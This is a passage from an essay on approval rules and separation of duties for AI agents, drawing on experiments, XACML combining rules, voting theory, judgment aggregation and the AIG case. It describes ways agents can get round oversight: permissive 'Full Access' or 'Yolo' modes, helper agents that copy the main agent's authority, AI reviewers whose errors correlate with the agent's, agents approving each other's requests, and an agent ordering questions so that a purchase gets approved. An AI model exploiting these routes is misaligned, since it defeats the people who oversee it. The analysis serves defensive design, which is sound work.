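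*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle with 192 participants in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a participant playing a client could offer money to one playing an official. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or accept it and deliver a favour. The favour earned the client 16 units, cost the official four and cost outsiders 24. In some sessions, two officials made the decision jointly, though each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The corrupt deal failed unless they agreed, so either official could veto it.

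Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 47% of the time with two who each received as much as a lone official would have. When the two had to share the bribe, the rate was still 42%. If they had decided independently, the veto should have made successful bribery rarer or left it unchanged. Pairs responded more strongly to large bribes than individuals did, and were better at working out that a steady exchange of favours was profitable. Schikora concluded from their behaviour and messages that arguments about profit had crowded out concern for the people harmed.

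The ability to talk may explain much of this. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student project with 177 participants who played for snacks, compared pairs of officials who could chat before deciding with pairs who could not. Individual officials accepted bribes about equally often, 50% of the time without chat and 52% with it. But both members of a pair accepted 25% of bribes without chat and 41% with it. Independent decisions would produce the 25%, since half of a half is a quarter, while the 41% implies a correlation of nearly 0.6 between the two officials' decisions. Joint rejections also rose with chat, from 25% to 38%, so chatting made pairs agree more often both when accepting and when rejecting bribes.

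Earlier experiments fit this pattern. Horten reports that Frank and colleagues let groups in China and Germany talk and found no reduction in corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch added the second person on the briber's side. Two would-be bribers, who could not communicate, both had to agree to pay. This reduced bribes over repeated rounds but had no effect in a single round. These studies differ in more than communication, so Horten's direct comparison is more relevant evidence, though it is small.

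None of these games fully tests Simon and Zurko's argument. In Schikora's, the client offered the bribe to both officials at once and nobody could report anybody. An employee who wants to steal from a real company has to approach a colleague first, and the colleague may report it to management. The experiments do undermine the assumption that if two people each hold a veto, at least one of them is likely to be honest. They also give a company a reason to collect each approver's verdict before the approvers discuss the order. Finance and Operations will still have to talk if their conditions clash, but by then the software will have recorded each one's independent verdict.

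### How many participants an AI agent needs

An AI agent can take over several jobs that accountants keep separate. The agent that buys the cooling units already chooses the supplier and writes the order. If it also records the delivery and matches the invoice, the company's records depend on the same system that made the purchase. The software around the agent and how the company has set it up determine whether a second participant is actually required.

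In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured this for three agents that write and run software: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes that require some authority, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file. For each of 13 configurations, they worked out which outcomes were possible and the smallest group of participants that could bring each one about. The participants were the agent, its user and, in some configurations, a second AI model that reviews requests. These groups resemble Zhu and colleagues' sufficient sets, which the company writes down, but Chen and colleagues derived theirs from how the systems operate.

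| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Agent alone is enough | Second participant needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 (the user) |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 279 (an AI reviewer) |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 (the user) |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 (the user) |
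| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 (the user) |

A mode's name is a poor guide to what it does. Codex's "Full Access" mode adds only two outcomes, but it lets the agent bring about alone the 279 outcomes that used to require a reviewer. OpenCode's Plan mode, which its makers intend mainly for planning, allows exactly the same outcomes as its Build mode, and the agent can bring about all of them alone. Gemini CLI's Plan mode, by contrast, limits the agent to 76 outcomes.

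Gemini CLI can also add an AI reviewer to each of its modes. With the reviewer in Default mode, 473 outcomes require three participants (the agent, the user and the reviewer), 68 require two, and the agent can still bring about 11 alone. The number of possible outcomes stays at 552, so the reviewer adds a check without making any outcome impossible.

Adding another agent does not necessarily add a check. Chen and colleagues call it authority separation when the new agent's agreement is necessary, and authority replication when the new agent can do the same things independently. They score a participant by giving it one point for each outcome it can achieve alone, half a point if it needs one other participant and a third if it needs two, and averaging over all 599 outcomes. Codex in its Ask mode scores (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. A helper agent that it starts also scores 0.764, and the original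 agent's score does not fall, because neither needs the other. But the score of Gemini CLI's main agent in Default mode drops from 0.527 to 0.338 when the AI reviewer has to agree.

These counts weight every outcome equally and show only that a second participant must take part. A user who approves every request by reflex counts as much as one who reads them. The counts also do not distinguish a human reviewer from an AI one, so Codex's first two modes look identical.

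### AI reviewers and the price of a second check

The two modes are arguably not equally safe. If the agent and the reviewer run on the same model, or on models with similar training, they are likely to misread a contract in the same way, and both may accept a false statement in a supplier's document. The formula for two checkers applies here too: if each misses 10% of harmful requests and their misses correlate at 0.9, both miss 9.1%, so adding the second model lowers the miss rate by only 0.9 percentage points. If three departments each handed their approval to a copy of one model, their three approvals would provide little more independent checking than one.

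A company can measure how strongly its AI reviewers' errors correlate. It could plant known faults in a set of test orders, give the orders to both models and count how often both miss the same fault. A person probably makes different mistakes from a language model, which is a reason to keep a human as the second participant for important steps, even if the person is less accurate overall. Using models from different developers might also help, but the company would need to run the same test to confirm it.

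Agents can collude too. According to an industry analysis quoted in Jing (2026), *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a human can't approve their own request, but agents can if they route requests through each other. The company's rule therefore needs to count agents as a single participant if they answer to the same person or if one of them started the others.

Jing also measured how often separation blocks legitimate work. The design, which divides an agent's actions among a planner, a gate that applies fixed rules, an executor and an auditor, wrongly refused six of the 54 harmless tasks in the benchmark (11.1%). The sample is small and comes from one researcher's test cases. The gate was also a program rather than a person, so human approvers might refuse more or fewer. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 legitimate requests a week would have about 11 refused, and somebody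 would have to sort them out. If the company lets the person who asked for a task overrule its refusal, that person can again complete the task alone.

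## Rules for combining several verdicts

When several people judge the same order, the company needs a combining rule to turn their verdicts into one decision. Suppose Finance and Operations approve an order for cooling units and Legal rejects it. The agent can't place the order if any rejection blocks it, but can if one approval is enough or the majority decides. The company may instead rank the verdicts and follow the first applicable one on a list, the most specific, the most recent, or the one from the most senior person. Whether the agent can place the order then depends on the ranking.

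### Five rules from access control

The most exact definitions come from access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what. OASIS, an industry standards body, maintains XACML, a language for writing access policies. *XACML v4.0*, the 2024 draft of the latest version, justifies a common language partly on the grounds that departments such as Legal and Finance may each manage part of a company's security policy.

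In XACML, a policy gives one of four results for a request: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that the policy doesn't cover the request. Indeterminate means that the software couldn't work out the answer, for example because information was missing. The software also records whether an Indeterminate result might have been a Permit, a Deny or either. Human approvers give similar answers: yes, no, "this isn't my field" and "I can't tell without seeing the contract". Silence is closer to Indeterminate than to NotApplicable, since the missing reply might have been a rejection.

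OASIS defines five basic rules for combining these results:

- **Deny-overrides:** One Deny gives Deny. Without one, the result is Indeterminate if any unresolved policy might have denied the request. Otherwise, one Permit gives Permit.
- **Permit-overrides:** This is the mirror image, with Permit and Deny exchanged.
- **First-applicable:** The software goes down a list in order and takes the first result other than NotApplicable. If that result is Indeterminate, it stops there.
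- **Deny-unless-permit:** One Permit gives Permit, and anything else gives Deny.
- **Permit-unless-deny:** One Deny gives Deny, and anything else gives Permit.

The table applies them to an order that Finance and Security both have policies about, with Finance first on the list.

| Results | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
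| Finance permits, Security denies | Deny | Permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Finance permits, Security can't tell | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Finance permits, Security's policy doesn't apply | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Neither policy applies | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny | Permit |

The names are easy to misread. Under deny-unless-permit, a single Permit outweighs any number of Denies, although the name sounds strict. Under permit-unless-deny, a single Deny blocks an order, but an order that nobody has judged goes through.

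All five rules permit the order when Finance approves and Security's policy doesn't apply. Security's policy may well return NotApplicable if the agent's request leaves out the supplier's remote access, and then the order goes through without Security's approval even under deny-overrides. "Any rejection blocks" is therefore weaker than "everyone must approve". None of OASIS's standard rules requires a Permit from everyone or takes a majority vote, though users can define their own. Zhu and colleagues' proposed lists of sufficient sets can express the stricter requirement, because a list containing only {F, O, L, S} requires all four signatures.

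An earlier version of XACML had a rule, "only-one-applicable", that treated overlapping authority as a fault. WSO2's *Introduction to XACML 3.0 Policies* explains that the rule returns NotApplicable if no policy covers the request and Indeterminate if more than one does. A request involving payment in advance, which concerns both Finance and Legal, would have returned Indeterminate, and somebody would have had to work out whose decision it was. OASIS removed the rule in version 4.0.

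In XACML, a Permit can also come with an obligation, which is something the software must do when it carries out the decision. Finance's condition of payment on delivery would be one. The combining rules compare only the decisions, so for the original cooling-unit order, deny-overrides would return Permit with three obligations, even though nobody could fulfil all three.

### The more specific, higher or later verdict

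Lawyers have long resolved conflicts between laws with three maxims: the specific law prevails over the general one, the higher over the lower, and the later over the earlier. A company can apply all three to conflicting verdicts, but each has limits.

Letting the more specific verdict win works well for exceptions, such as when Finance forbids payment in advance but allows it for one trusted supplier. With the first-applicable rule, the company does this by listing the exception above the general ban. If the software can't determine whether the exception applies, it returns Indeterminate instead of moving on to the ban, so a person can look into it. Specificity gives no answer when two verdicts merely overlap. "No advance payments above $50,000" and "advance payments are fine for cooling equipment" both cover the $180,000 order, and neither is a special case of the other. Specificity can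 also give a bad answer when the verdicts come from different departments. Operations' approval of this particular order is more specific than Legal's ban on a type of contract, but that doesn't justify overriding the ban.

Rank settles a disagreement between the head of Finance and the deputy, but not one between Finance and Legal. Following the latest verdict works when one person changes their mind. If the latest verdict also prevailed among different people, whoever wanted the order could keep asking until somebody approved it. The two rules can also conflict, as when the deputy approves an order that the head of Finance rejected last week. Lawyers generally put rank first, and a company that does the same would keep the rejection in force until the head withdrew it.

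### What agent toolkits do

Software for AI agents often names several approvers without a rule for combining their answers. In Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for its agent governance toolkit, the sample policy requires approval for every transfer and lists the treasury and compliance teams as approvers. But the function that collects approvals returns only one decision, in one person's name. In the demonstration, it returns an approval from Treasury, and the software transfers $5,000 with no answer from Compliance.

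The tutorial gives no rule for a transfer that Treasury approves and Compliance rejects. A developer could write the function to wait for both teams. If the function used only the first reply, whichever team answered faster would decide.

Microsoft's software refuses an action that needs approval if nobody has set up an approval function, if the function fails, or if no answer comes within a time limit, which is five minutes by default. Nobody can approve an action that a written rule forbids. But the sample policy allows any action that no rule mentions.

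*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines how written policies combine, with a violation of any mandatory condition resulting in refusal. A third result, Approve, suspends the agent's work until the company's approval process is complete. The definition does not specify how to combine several people's answers, which is left to that process.

Some tools count votes. ShoreGuard, a small open-source tool described in the guide *Approval Workflows (Quorum)*, lets a company name the eligible voters and set the number of approvals it needs. If too few approvals arrive by a deadline, the next vote triggers an alert to a person on call. TruthVouch's *Multi-Stakeholder Approvals*, which covers changes to a company's AI policies, offers a choice of one, two or three approvals, and an optional setting approves a change automatically if nobody responds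 within a set number of days. Microsoft's toolkit, by contrast, blocks a transfer if nobody responds.

### How often each rule goes wrong

A combining rule can fail by letting a bad request through or by blocking a good one. Suppose three overseers judge the same question, each is wrong 10% of the time on good and bad requests alike, and their errors are independent.

This example assumes three overseers who each err 10% of the time, independently of one another. If all three must approve, a bad request passes only when all three err, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. A good request passes only when all three are right, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so the rule blocks the other 27.1%. If one approval is enough, 27.1% of bad requests pass and 0.1% of good requests are blocked. Under majority rule, the decision is wrong when exactly two overseers err (3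 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%.

| Rule | Bad requests that pass | Good requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 10% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| One approval suffices | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which compares two ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval at each successive level. In a polyarchy, any unit can accept a project alone, including one that another unit has rejected. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones. An agent that asks the deputy in Finance after the head has refused creates a small polyarchy, because approval from either person is then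 enough.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which all n members judge every project and at least k must approve it. If each member approves a given type of project with probability p, the committee accepts it with probability

h = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. With n = 3 and p = 0.1 for bad projects or 0.9 for good ones, the formula gives the figures in the table.

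They also showed that the best number of required approvals rises with the size of the committee, though by less than one for each new member. A company that adds approvers without changing the requirement therefore relaxes its checks. With three overseers, a two-approval rule lets through 2.8% of bad requests. With five, the same rule lets through 8.1%, because there are more pairs of people who could both approve a bad request by mistake. Requiring three approvals out of five lowers this to 0.9%.

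The rules also differ in workload. A committee of three always does three reviews. In a hierarchy, the first rejection ends the process, so with these error rates a good request takes 2.71 reviews on average and a bad one 1.11. In a polyarchy, the first approval ends it, so a good request takes 1.11 reviews on average and a bad one 2.71. Asking one person at a time reduces the number of reviews, which helps when they are expensive, but it usually takes longer than asking everyone at once.

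All these figures are based on the assumption that errors are independent, and correlated errors would make extra overseers less useful. Sah and Stiglitz also assume that members share the same goals and differ only in how they judge the same project.

### Approvers who answer different questions

Finance judges the price, Operations judges the delivery date, and Legal judges whether the contract is lawful. If the price and delivery date are fine but the contract is unlawful, Finance and Operations should approve and Legal should reject. Under a majority vote, the agent then places an unlawful order even though nobody has made a mistake.

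If each department still judges its own question correctly 90% of the time, Finance and Operations both approve the unlawful order 81% of the time, which is enough for a majority. In another 1.8% of cases, one of them wrongly rejects it but Legal wrongly approves it. In total, 82.8% of such orders pass, compared with 2.8% when all three overseers judge the same question.

Requiring all three approvals works much better, but not as well as the earlier table suggests. An unlawful order passes if Legal errs and the other two approve, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1% of the time, not 0.1%. Only Legal checks for this fault, and the other departments stop the order only when they reject it by mistake. For more protection against unlawful orders, the company needs a second lawyer. Requiring both lawyers to approve would lower the figure to about 0.8%, if their errors are independent.

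Majority rule makes more sense inside a department. Three lawyers who disagree about what a clause means can vote on it, and the result counts as Legal's one verdict. Across departments, every department whose subject the order touches should have to approve it. (Votes on linked questions can also produce a set of answers that contradict each other.)

A tool that only counts approvals can't express this, because two people from Finance could fill both places. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), a proposed internet specification, requires distinct people with distinct keys, restricts which roles may sign, and can also fix the order of signatures.

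### When any approval is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a general argument against letting one approval suffice. They consider a group whose members can each start a project that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the group, but each has to estimate whether the project would do more good than harm. If each acts on their own estimate, the project goes ahead whenever the most optimistic member favours it. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them has badly overestimated the benefits.

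"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" models each person's estimate of a project's value as the true value plus a random error. Each person goes ahead if their estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a few European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

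The simplest remedy is a majority vote among those who could act, which comes close to the best possible result in the model. Without a vote, each person can demand stronger evidence. If the true values of projects also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should act only when their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only when it exceeds 1. Likewise, where one approval suffices, an approver's decision changes the outcome only if everyone else would refuse, so she should judge the order as if they had.

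Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer model suggests side effects, because many later tests are designed to find them. He considers the curse most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. By that standard, requiring only one approval is enough for a warehouse order that staff will inspect on arrival and can return, but it is a poor rule for giving a supplier access to the network, where an intruder could do damage before the next check.

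Others doubt that people act alone too often. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most such acts have done good and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues argue that this is compatible with the curse, because if people were otherwise too deferential, a bias towards acting alone may have brought them closer to the right balance. The objection is weaker inside a company, where someone who thinks the majority is wrong can usually take the matter to a manager.

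A commenter under the post points out that the argument is also limited by its assumption that everyone is trying to promote the common good. Departments often have narrower aims, so Operations may give its approval because it wants fast delivery rather than because it is optimistic about the order as a whole.

### When anyone can block

The curse also works in reverse. If anyone can veto a project, the most pessimistic person decides, and good projects are blocked too often. Bostrom and colleagues call the two cases formally equivalent.

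Self-interest adds a separate problem, which economists call the anticommons. An anticommons is underused because many people can each keep others out, whereas a commons, such as a shared pasture, is overused because nobody can. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) illustrates the problem with a car park near a village, where a driver needs both a green permit and a red one, each sold by a different person.

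Suppose drivers will pay 12 − 0.1Q dollars to park when there are Q cars, because crowding makes the car park less useful. A single owner earns most by charging $6. With several owners, each sets a price without regard to the others' income:

| Owners | Price each charges | Total price | Cars | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $6 | 60 | $360 |
| 2 | $4 | $8 | 40 | $320 |
| 3 | $3 | $9 | 30 | $270 |
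| 5 | $2 | $10 | 20 | $200 |

Each owner charges less than a single owner would, but the total price is higher. When one owner raises a price, some drivers leave and stop paying the other owners too, but the owner who raised the price ignores their loss. As the number of owners grows, use of the car park approaches zero.

A condition on an approval can benefit the department that sets it and burden another. If Finance requires payment on delivery, for example, it gains security while Operations bears the delay. If five departments each add one reasonable condition, the order may become useless or impossible. Buchanan and Yoon give the example of an investor in Sardinia who needed permits from several agencies, including the tourist board and the wildlife protection agency, to build a seaside and hunting resort. Any one of these agencies could stop the project.

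Buchanan and Yoon also note how officials differ from the owners in their model. Officials may not be seeking personal gain, and the law may let them refuse a permit only for good reason. Some of the projects they stop should be stopped. But officials who care intensely about a single aim may be harder to bargain with than owners who want money.

A company can use the same limits. It can require a reason for each rejection and accept only reasons within the department's scope, so that Legal can't veto a supplier it merely dislikes. It can also have a manager weigh conditions that burden other departments, much as a single owner of the car park would consider all the income. These measures reduce self-interested vetoes but not honest mistakes, so three fallible overseers would still block 27.1% of good requests.

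### Choosing a rule

When overseers judge the same question, the choice depends largely on how much each kind of error costs and how common bad requests are. Sah and Stiglitz combine these in one number:

β = (share of bad requests × loss from accepting one) / (share of good requests × gain from accepting one)

They prove that majority rule is best when β is 1 and the two kinds of error are equally likely, and that a higher β calls for more approvals. In their model, with three independent overseers who each err 10% of the time, one approval should suffice if β is between 1/729 and 1/9, a majority is best between 1/9 and 9, and all three should have to approve between 9 and 729. Below 1/729 it is better not to review requests at all, and above 729 the company should refuse every request.

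Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 950 are good and 50 bad, and that blocking a good one costs $1,000. The expected cost of errors is then:

| Loss from each bad request accepted | All must approve | Majority | One approval suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $257,500 | $28,000 | $14,500 |
| $20,000 | $258,450 | $54,600 | $271,950 |
| $500,000 | $282,450 | $726,600 | $6,775,950 |

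A company won't know these numbers precisely, but the differences are large enough that rough estimates are often enough. When an approval involves several departments, the same calculation can help decide how many people in each one must agree.

A bad request does less harm if the action can be undone. If the supplier lets the company cancel within a week, one approval could be enough to reserve the cooling units, and any department could cancel the order during that week. AWS recommends risk levels that depend partly on whether an action can be undone. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that people who disagree may keep reversing each other's actions, and some harm may occur before anyone notices it.

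Blocking or postponing a good request does more harm as the delay grows. If each of three approvers independently has an 80% chance of replying within a day, all three will reply in time in 51% of cases, at least two in 90%, and at least one in 99%. A rule that requires everyone's approval therefore suits a purchase that can wait, such as cooling units for next summer. Asking all the approvers at once instead of one after another saves time under any of the rules.

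The hardest requests are both urgent and irreversible. If the warehouse's cooling fails in July and the stock is spoiling, waiting for Legal may cost more than a bad contract would, but the company can't take back $180,000 once it has paid. It can prepare by naming one person who may approve emergency purchases alone, up to a fixed amount, and by having the departments review each one the next day.

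## Verdicts that do not fit together, and decisions nobody owns

The rules above combine verdicts on a single question, whether to place an order. They don't help with the original purchase, where no order can meet all three departments' conditions because the existing contract allows ten-day delivery only with payment in advance. Logicians call such a set of demands minimally inconsistent, which means nobody can meet all of them, but dropping any one makes it possible to meet the rest.

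The company could let the departments vote on each condition. Suppose each would give up a different one:

| | Pay on delivery? | Deliver in ten days? | Use the existing contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority's row describes an impossible order, even though each department's row describes one that might be possible. List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that majority voting can produce contradictions like this whenever the possible answers include a minimally inconsistent set of three or more. Requiring each answer to have the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the voters, where k is the size of the largest such set, prevents them. Here k is 3, so a condition needs more than two thirds, which means all three departments. None has that support, so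 the company would adopt no conditions and the agent would still have no instructions about what to order.

An agent can at least work out who needs to talk. Suppose Security has added a fourth condition, that the units come without remote access. The agent sets aside one condition at a time and checks whether it could meet the others. Without Security's condition the order is still impossible, so the agent leaves it out. Setting aside any of the other three makes an order possible, so Finance, Operations and Legal have to settle the conflict among themselves. This takes only one check per condition, but the agent has to repeat the process if there is a second conflict.

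### The doctrinal paradox

Judgment aggregation is the study of how groups combine answers to connected questions. It grew out of a puzzle about courts that the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described in 1986. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses a version in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

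| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on the two underlying questions and apply the law to the results. This difference in outcome is the doctrinal paradox. Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing it from the "discursive dilemma", the broader problem that a group can contradict itself when it votes on every question, even though each member is consistent.

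Majority views on the reasons for a decision can even support a conclusion that everyone rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks a different one of these conditions fails, so all three oppose the purchase. Yet two of the three workers accept each condition, so if the group followed its majority views on the conditions, it would buy the guard.

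List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. Their theorem covers any group that has to judge at least two separate claims and whether both are true. It places three requirements on the rule. Universal domain means the rule must work for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are complete and consistent. Anonymity means everyone's views count equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap opinions. Systematicity means the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. No rule that meets all three can guarantee that the group's answers will be complete, consistent and include everything they logically imply.

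The three judges' views show why. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both a valid contract and a breach. Under anonymity, only the number of supporters matters, and under systematicity, claims with equal support get the same treatment, so the court must accept all three claims or none. It cannot accept all three because they are inconsistent. If it accepts none, it rejects "not both" and must therefore accept "both", which implies that there was a valid contract, a claim it has also rejected.

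A company that divides questions by subject has given up two of these requirements. Legal's view counts for more than Finance's on contracts, which violates anonymity, and for less on payments, which violates systematicity. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* describes this as a possible solution. Specialists decide the questions in their own fields, and the group derives its conclusion from their answers. The result is consistent, but every member may disagree with it.

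### Following every specialist and overruling everyone

Suppose the company is considering a new supplier. Finance decides whether the supplier is solvent, meaning able to pay its debts. Legal decides whether solvency is enough to sign the contract. The departments also have opinions about each other's questions:

| | Is the supplier solvent? | Is solvency enough to sign? | Should we sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
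| Finance | Yes | No | No |
| Legal | No | Yes | No |
| Operations | No | Yes | No |
| Specialists' answers combined | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Finance thinks the supplier is solvent but doesn't consider solvency enough to justify signing the contract. Legal considers solvency enough but doesn't believe the supplier is solvent, and Operations agrees with Legal. Under the company's rules, the agent accepts Finance's answer on whether the supplier is solvent and Legal's answer on whether solvency is enough, so it signs a contract that all three departments oppose.

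A majority vote on each question would give "not solvent", "solvency is enough" and "don't sign", which are consistent. The inconsistency comes from giving the specialists the final say. But a majority vote would let Legal and Operations overrule Finance about a supplier's accounts, which the company wanted to avoid when it divided the work.

*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives an example with the same structure. Half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half answers yes to its own question and no to the other's. The experts' answers together imply that emissions will cause global warming, but every member of the committee rejects that conclusion.

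They prove that this can happen whenever the questions are connected, meaning roughly that the answer to any question can limit the answer to any other once the group has settled the rest. If two or more members each have the final say on a question, no rule can respect those rights, follow every unanimous judgment and stay consistent for all possible combinations of views. They construct a clash from two specialist answers that are each compatible with some further claim but together contradict it. Here the answers are "solvent" and "enough", and the claim is "don't sign". One specialist can then hold the first answer, another the second, and everybody can accept the claim.

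The theorem also holds if whole departments have the final say, even if only their unanimous decisions are final. It still holds if each specialist can only veto answers in their field, provided the group has to answer every question. A company therefore can't avoid the problem by giving its specialist overseers only a veto. The theorem generalises the economist Amartya Sen's "liberal paradox" of 1970, in which respecting people's rights over their private affairs can conflict with a preference that everyone shares.

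Signing may still be the right decision. Finance opposes the contract on legal grounds, and Legal opposes it on financial grounds. If each department is much better at judging its own question, the combined answer may be more reliable than the unanimous one. Dietrich and List leave this open because it depends on how competent the members are and how independently they judge. But a unanimous refusal may also mean that the company asked the wrong questions. For example, Finance may know that the supplier is solvent today but depends on a single customer, a financial risk that neither question allowed it to report with authority.

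### What each way out gives up

**Deciding the premises first** gives the specialists' answer, "sign", and a clear reason for it, but the company may then go against a unanimous view. It also rewards dishonesty, because Legal, which opposes the contract, can stop it by dishonestly answering that solvency isn't enough. List shows how a judge could do the same in the contract case by pretending to believe there was no breach.

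**Deciding the conclusion directly** means asking each department only whether to sign. All three refuse, so the company doesn't sign, but it has no agreed reason. The agent can't tell whether to look for a supplier with better finances or ask this one for a guarantee. When a contract must meet several conditions to be sound, this method is also much better at stopping bad contracts than at approving good ones, as List shows for large groups that vote.

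**Ranking the questions** means settling them one at a time and keeping each answer unless earlier answers have already determined it. In List's version the group votes on each question. If specialists decide the questions in their fields instead, and everyone decides about signing, the result depends entirely on the order:

| Order of questions | Solvent? | Enough? | Sign? | Who is overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
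| Solvent, enough, sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three departments, on signing |
| Sign, solvent, enough | Yes | No | No | Legal, on its own question |
| Sign, enough, solvent | No | Yes | No | Finance, on its own question |

Whoever sets the order of the questions can thus choose the outcome. An agent trying to finish the purchase would leave the question about signing until last. The company should fix the order before it knows the answers, and the agent should be unable to change it.

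Dietrich and List also show that the clash disappears if at least one member accepts the specialists' answers or has no opinion on their questions. If Operations had accepted Finance's view on solvency and Legal's view on whether it was enough, it would have favoured signing. Signing would then not have overruled a unanimous refusal, but the contract would have been no better. Many approval forms have a similar effect because they ask each department only about its own subject, so the agent signs without anyone learning that every department would have refused.

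**A final review** can catch this if each department states on the form both its answer to its own question and whether the company should go ahead. The software can then stop the order when the specialists' answers imply "sign" but the departments all say "don't". List and Pettit suggest giving one person the power to decide only when such a contradiction arises, with a right of appeal for the others. They see company directors as having a similar role. The drawback is that specialists no longer have the final say in their own fields. In the example, though, the reviewer might not have to overrule anybody, because she could ask Finance why solvency isn't enough and learn about the single customer.

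### How gaps arise

A contradiction leaves traces, because the clashing answers are on record. A gap can leave a record in which everything looks approved.

The simplest gap is a part of the work outside every approver's scope, such as the supplier's remote access when the company has no security team. A company can close this gap in advance by naming someone to decide everything the routing table doesn't assign, though that person still needs to hear about the remote access.

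Other gaps arise when approved parts are combined. Suppose Legal accepts a contract with no refunds because the company normally pays on delivery. Finance separately agrees to pay in advance because the company's contracts normally allow refunds. Each decision is reasonable and the agent can comply with both, so there is no conflict. But the company could lose $180,000 if the supplier fails to deliver, and nobody has accepted that risk.

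The company can ask approvers to write down what they are assuming. If Legal had written "No refunds, assuming payment on delivery", the agent would have seen that Finance's decision undermined Legal's. Better routing doesn't solve this problem, because the two decisions belong to Finance and Legal, and both have already signed. The company also can't appoint an approver for every combination, since an order with ten parts has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

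A gap can also open if the facts change after everyone has approved. For example, Finance may check the supplier's accounts on Monday, the supplier may lose its main customer on Thursday, and the agent may pay on Friday. Comparing the order with the approved version wouldn't reveal the problem, because the order is the same. An expiry date limits how long an approval can be used, but a one-week limit wouldn't prevent this payment. It would be safer to record the facts each approval depends on and recheck them just before payment. Software can recheck a price or a delivery date, but Finance may have to reassess the supplier's solvency.

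### AIG before 2008

The insurance company American International Group (AIG) shows how divided supervision can fail on a much larger scale. In September 2008 it needed a government rescue, which CNNMoney's *Bailout watchdog* (2010) puts at $182 billion. Its unit AIG Financial Products had sold enormous amounts of credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller compensates the buyer if a debt goes unpaid. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, the AIG chapter of the official US report on the crisis, the company sold them without putting up initial collateral, setting aside reserves or hedging the risk.

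State supervisors oversaw AIG's insurance businesses, but deregulation barred them from regulating the swaps, even though these worked much like insurance. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that regulated savings banks, supervised the parent company because AIG owned one. OTS testimony to Congress (2010) put that bank's assets at $1.1 billion, about a thousandth of what the whole group had held before the rescue.

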